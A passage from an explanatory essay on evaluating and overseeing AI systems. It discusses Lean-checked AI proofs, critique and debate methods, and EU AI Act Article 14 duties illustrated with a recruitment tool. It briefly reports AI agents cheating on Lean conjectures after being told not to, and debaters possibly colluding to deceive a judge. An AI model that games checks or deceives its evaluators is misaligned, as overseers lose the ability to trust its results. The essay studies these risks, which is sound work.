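In mathematics, evaluators can sometimes avoid these uncertainties. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

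Each step of a proof in Lean must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Software checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses that people can replay an AI-written proof without using AI. The result of the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the agents were or whether their written reasoning was honest.

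Putting a long proof into this form used to be prohibitively expensive. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that this one would have taken people 132,800 hours, while OpenAI's model needed 17. (The comparison is loose, because the estimate rests on a guess about how dense research papers are, and many copies of a model can work at once.)

People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. OpenAI's theorem establishes what the official description of the problem calls statement C, which allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without that force. Someone who heard only that "the equations can blow up" might think the agents had proved this for a fluid with no outside force. Lean's check would not reveal this mistake, because it covers only the theorem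 as written in the file.

The definitions need the same care. In Lean's whole numbers, which start at zero, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula can look familiar and mean something else. A theorem can also be trivially true if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Authors can add assumptions too, though Lean will list the axioms a proof uses. These checks matter when the author is an AI. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures in Lean, 14 percent cheated after being told not to. De Moura argues that people need to be able to read formal mathematics, which is easier than writing it. Reading a theorem and its definitions is also far less work than checking 166 pages.

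Few other tasks allow this, because somebody must first state exactly what a correct answer is. That is possible for some programs. A programmer might ask for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the programmer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Cook suggests verifying that a set of security policies is consistent, but consistent policies could still let the wrong people in.

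Nobody knows how to write such a requirement for a fair summary, a wise treatment or a safe diamond. A proof could show that the vault's software follows its rules when the camera sends a certain signal, but no proof about the software could show that the camera is showing the room, because that depends on facts outside the software.

### Knowledge or a change of trust

Researchers hope that critiques and debates will let people evaluate answers they cannot check themselves. A sceptic could reply that the evaluator has only shifted their trust from one AI system to another.

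The sceptic's view has considerable support. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the experiments started from the same partly trained model, so they may overlook the same faults, and a reviewer cannot inspect a fault that neither reports. McAleese and colleagues themselves warn that critics could bias people's judgements in new ways. Debaters are often copies of one model, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Better help may not solve the vault problem either. Christiano and colleagues argue that if people get more help labelling the training data, the reporter could learn to predict what a person with that help would believe.

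But trust alone cannot explain the results of the story debates. Two copies of the same model disagreed, so a judge who trusted the AI would have had no reason to prefer either answer. The judges must have used something in the arguments, and they chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time. If they were equally good at rejecting a false answer and accepting a true one, their d′ was about 2.3, compared with 0.5 for people without help. The reviewers who deleted CriticGPT's imaginary bugs were also not simply deferring to the AI.

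Asking evaluators about something the AI did not discuss can show what they have learned. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate on one claim and then judge a related claim about the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after. The researchers say the benefit carried over, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so the participants may have learned nothing they could apply to other claims.

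People can gain knowledge by relying on a tool they haven't checked themselves. Radiologists trust a scanner without checking its physics, and mathematicians who accept the Navier–Stokes proof trust Lean. Their trust is justified because people have tested these tools on cases with known answers, and nobody trained the tools to win approval. An evaluator could also test an AI critic by planting errors and counting how many it finds, but this works only for errors that somebody knows how to plant. In the vault example, the owner could test the reporter only on staged thefts that the owner had been able to think of.

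## What the EU AI Act requires overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, makes part of epistemic access a legal requirement. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee any system the Act classes as high-risk, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk.

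The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 13, it must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or leave the deployer to put it in place.

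Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. If a recruiter understands nothing about the tool they oversee, the provider or the employer may have broken the law, but the recruiter has not.

### The five clauses, applied to a recruitment tool

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Suppose a company hires warehouse managers with the help of an AI tool like the one in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). The tool extracts facts from each CV, compares them with the job description, scores the applicants and gives a recruiter a shortlist. One applicant has ten years' experience, but the tool jumbles the two columns of their CV, misses the experience and gives them 41 out of 100.

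Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. Their examples of evidence are mostly documents and tests of the tool, but showing that a recruiter understands the tool also requires testing the recruiter.

Clause (a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The company could test this by giving the recruiter a batch of old applications, some with scores it knows to be wrong, and calculating the recruiter's d′. The batch should include two-column CVs and other formats that the tool handles badly. A signature confirming that the recruiter has read the manual would be weak evidence of these abilities.

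Clause (b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. VDE summarises this as "prevention of automation bias", which overstates it. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, and it still misled them. A recruiter could likewise pass a quiz on automation bias and still accept the score of 41. A more informative test is to have recruiters judge some applications with the scores and some without, plant a few wrong scores, and count how often a wrong score turns a good judgement into a bad one. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because automation bias is only one of many psychological influences on an overseer. The clause doesn't cover others, such as exhaustion and motivation.

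Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. For this clause, Punzi and colleagues ask which tools the provider supplies, and their sample evidence is the output of those tools. That would show that an explanation exists, but not that anyone reads it correctly. An easy test is to ask recruiters what a score means. Some recruitment tools measure how similar a CV is to the job description, so a recruiter who takes a score of 72 from such a tool as a 72 percent chance that the candidate will do the job well is misreading its scores.

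Clause (d) lets overseers decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Here the company would have to show that the recruiter can put the rejected applicant on the shortlist and that the applicant then gets an interview. The company's procedures matter as much as its software. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they cannot think of a good explanation.

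Clause (e) covers intervening in the system's operation, or interrupting it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still. A safe state is less obvious for a recruitment tool. If the recruiter stops it halfway through a batch, and another program sends rejection emails to everyone without a score, stopping the tool does harm. A rehearsal with invented applicants would reveal this problem. It would also show whether the recruiter knows how to stop the tool and knows which messages have already gone out.

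### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

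The legal scholar Johann Laux criticised an earlier draft of this rule for not explaining why biometrics needs two overseers when other uses need one. Laux also argues that two people are too few for their errors to cancel out, so a rule meant to improve competence should require a third.

Whether a third person helps depends on how the group decides. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 25 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. These numbers are hypothetical:

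| | False matches confirmed (%) | True matches rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25 | 10 |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 6 | 19 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 16 | 3 |

Two reviewers protect innocent people better than three do, but they also miss more true matches. That seems a reasonable trade-off if a false match could lead to someone's arrest. But the benefit depends on the reviewers judging independently. If both see the same high similarity score, or the second knows that the first has confirmed the match, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second reviewer adds little protection.

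### What the text names and what it leaves implicit

The five clauses cover some kinds of knowledge much better than others:

| What the overseer needs to know | Coverage in the Act |
|---|---|
| What the system can and cannot do | Named in Article 14(4)(a) and in the instructions under Article 13 |
| Whether it is working properly now | Named in 14(4)(a), as detecting anomalies and malfunctions |
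| What an output means | Named in 14(4)(c) |
| Whether the system read its input correctly | Absent from 14(4); Article 13 covers general specifications for input data |
| Which interventions are available | Partly named in 14(4)(d) and (e); Article 13 requires a description of oversight measures |
| What an intervention will do | Named only for a stop, which must lead to a safe state |
| Which of the possible results is best | Left implicit in the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and rights |

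Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input, although understanding it can be as important as understanding the output. For the applicant with the two-column CV, a score of 41 may be reasonable given the jumbled text, and "little relevant experience" would accurately explain how the tool reached that score. To find the mistake, the recruiter has to open the CV or see what the tool extracted from it, much as the Allegheny screeners had to open the family's records.

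Other articles of the Act make the omission less serious. Article 13 requires the instructions to include specifications for input data where appropriate, and Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the relevance and representativeness of any input data they control. A careful provider would therefore warn employers about two-column CVs. But neither article expressly requires the tool to show the recruiter what it extracted from this applicant's CV.

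The Act's requirements cover the effects of interventions less fully. Clause (d) lets the recruiter override a score but doesn't require the recruiter to know what effects the override will have. Adding one applicant to the shortlist might push another off it. If the tool learns from recruiters' decisions, an override could also change the scores of later applicants. Clause (e) covers intervening in the system's operation, but the safe state it requires results from stopping the system. It doesn't cover the effects of changing a setting, answering a question from the system or restoring an old version.

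In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an exception to clause (e) for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, but the final text does not include it. A court could still decide that effective oversight requires some knowledge of an intervention's effects, because a person who does not know what an override does cannot reliably use it to reduce risk. "Addressing" anomalies, in clause (a), also seems to require some idea of what would fix them. However, a provider who wanted to do the minimum could reasonably reject both readings.

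The provider sometimes lacks the knowledge it is supposed to pass on. Many recruitment tools probably rely on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer only has to give the provider high-level information, while the more detailed documentation is for the authorities. Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to settle the rest in a written agreement, but a small provider may have little bargaining power. If the developer updates the model and the tool's scores shift, the recruiter's knowledge of the tool's weaknesses may be out of date before the provider notices.

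### When the duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. A head scan tool that counts as a medical device would normally come under the later date.

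The same regulation weakened a separate duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development. The weakened duty does not replace the stricter duty in Article 26 to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, they missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

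The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German listing, says the public comment period ends on 7 October 2026. The draft's table of contents suggests that it will fill some of the gaps in Article 14. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Other headings cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and how to keep biometric reviewers independent. There is also a clause on testing for automation bias, which would go well beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. However, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing, describes the document as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so an employer that only uses a recruitment tool may get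 less help from it.

If the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. Sterz and colleagues stress that this is only a presumption. A court could still find that oversight that met the standard was ineffective, and courts will have to work out what "effective" means.

The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Its overview lists guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, but neither covers what an overseer must know.

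### Deciding and correcting

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, already gives job applicants some protection. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" is a weakness, because an employer might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "approve".

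*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains the difference between this rule and Article 14 in terms of cause and effect. If no applicant is rejected until the recruiter clicks a button, the recruiter is a necessary part of the decision. The paper calls this role constitutive and compares it to a gate. If the tool rejects everyone below 50 by itself and the recruiter can reinstate applicants, the recruiter's role is corrective, like a switch. This is a more exact version of the distinction between people "in" and "on" the loop.

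They read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 2,000 times without looking would meet that requirement without protecting anyone. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which they define as a corrective role in which the overseer is systematically prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. A switch that meets this standard can therefore protect applicants better than a gate whose overseer approves everything without looking.

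One person can have both roles, but the roles may conflict. A recruiter who has to fill ten jobs by Friday has a reason to accept the shortlist and get on with the interviews. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to flag where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Baum and Laux's distinction is useful, but it fits the AI Act imperfectly. Clause (b) singles out systems that advise human decision-makers, who are usually gates. The two-person check also looks like a gate, since the deployer may not act on the match without it. Baum and Laux could reply that the same people also have a corrective role, or that the check corrects the identification process even though the later decision depends on it. They also make clear that they are not interpreting the Act's own terms. Still, the applicant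 with the two-column CV needs a recruiter who can recognise the mistake and do something about it, whichever role the recruiter has.

Article 22 is also stronger in practice than its wording suggests. Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The same reasoning might apply to a recruitment score that recruiters almost always follow, although a court would have to decide that.

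### Whether the law legitimises flawed systems

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people mostly cannot do what many of them require. He argued that these policies are worse than useless, because promising human oversight makes it easier to justify using a flawed system. An agency can answer complaints about its algorithm by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

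Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before a public body uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. If there is no such evidence, the public body should run experiments with people and the algorithm together.

The experiments on clinicians partly support this argument, since neither warnings nor training reliably protected them from wrong advice. But the knee-scan clinicians and the Allegheny screeners overcame many wrong outputs, so oversight is possible. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before working out what would make it effective.

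Article 14 requires systems that people can *effectively* oversee, so a provider may not sell a tool for recruitment if nobody can oversee it effectively in that use. On this reading, Article 14 does not legitimise flawed tools, and Green's evidence is a reason to keep them off the market.

This defence is weakest on enforcement. A company that sells a recruitment tool normally assesses its own compliance, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test the tool with real overseers. If the final standard keeps its clause on testing for automation bias, the law will come closer to Green's proposal. Even then, a provider's test with a few volunteers would not show how a particular employer's recruiters behave when they have 2,000 applications to review by a deadline.

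Laux agrees with Green that institutions matter more than individual vigilance, but sees a limit to asking for proof. People can agree fairly easily that a safety system should prevent deaths, but they have no comparable agreement on what makes a shortlist fair. A report full of fairness test results could therefore give a false impression of certainty.

Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The proposal borrows six principles from democratic government: public justification, limited terms for those who do the checking, group decisions, limits on each institution's powers, a right to challenge decisions, and transparency. For example, if the vendor of a recruitment tool picks its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to get hired again. Rotating auditors weakens that incentive, but each new auditor has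 to learn how the tool works. Laux accepts this trade-off and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. The principles are mainly for public bodies, and a private employer would have less reason to adopt them voluntarily.

Human oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that it provides a person who can be held legally accountable, since an AI system cannot be liable, and that it leaves room for empathy. They describe a teacher who learns that a student with poor marks is caring for siblings and gives the student more time. A recruiter could make a similar allowance for a two-year gap in a CV, but only after learning about the applicant's circumstances, which a score does not show.

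Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and say it lacks provisions on organisation-wide oversight and on how long oversight should last. Under the current law, an employer could already test its recruiters on applications with known errors before buying a tool, and refuse to buy one whose mistakes the recruiters cannot find.
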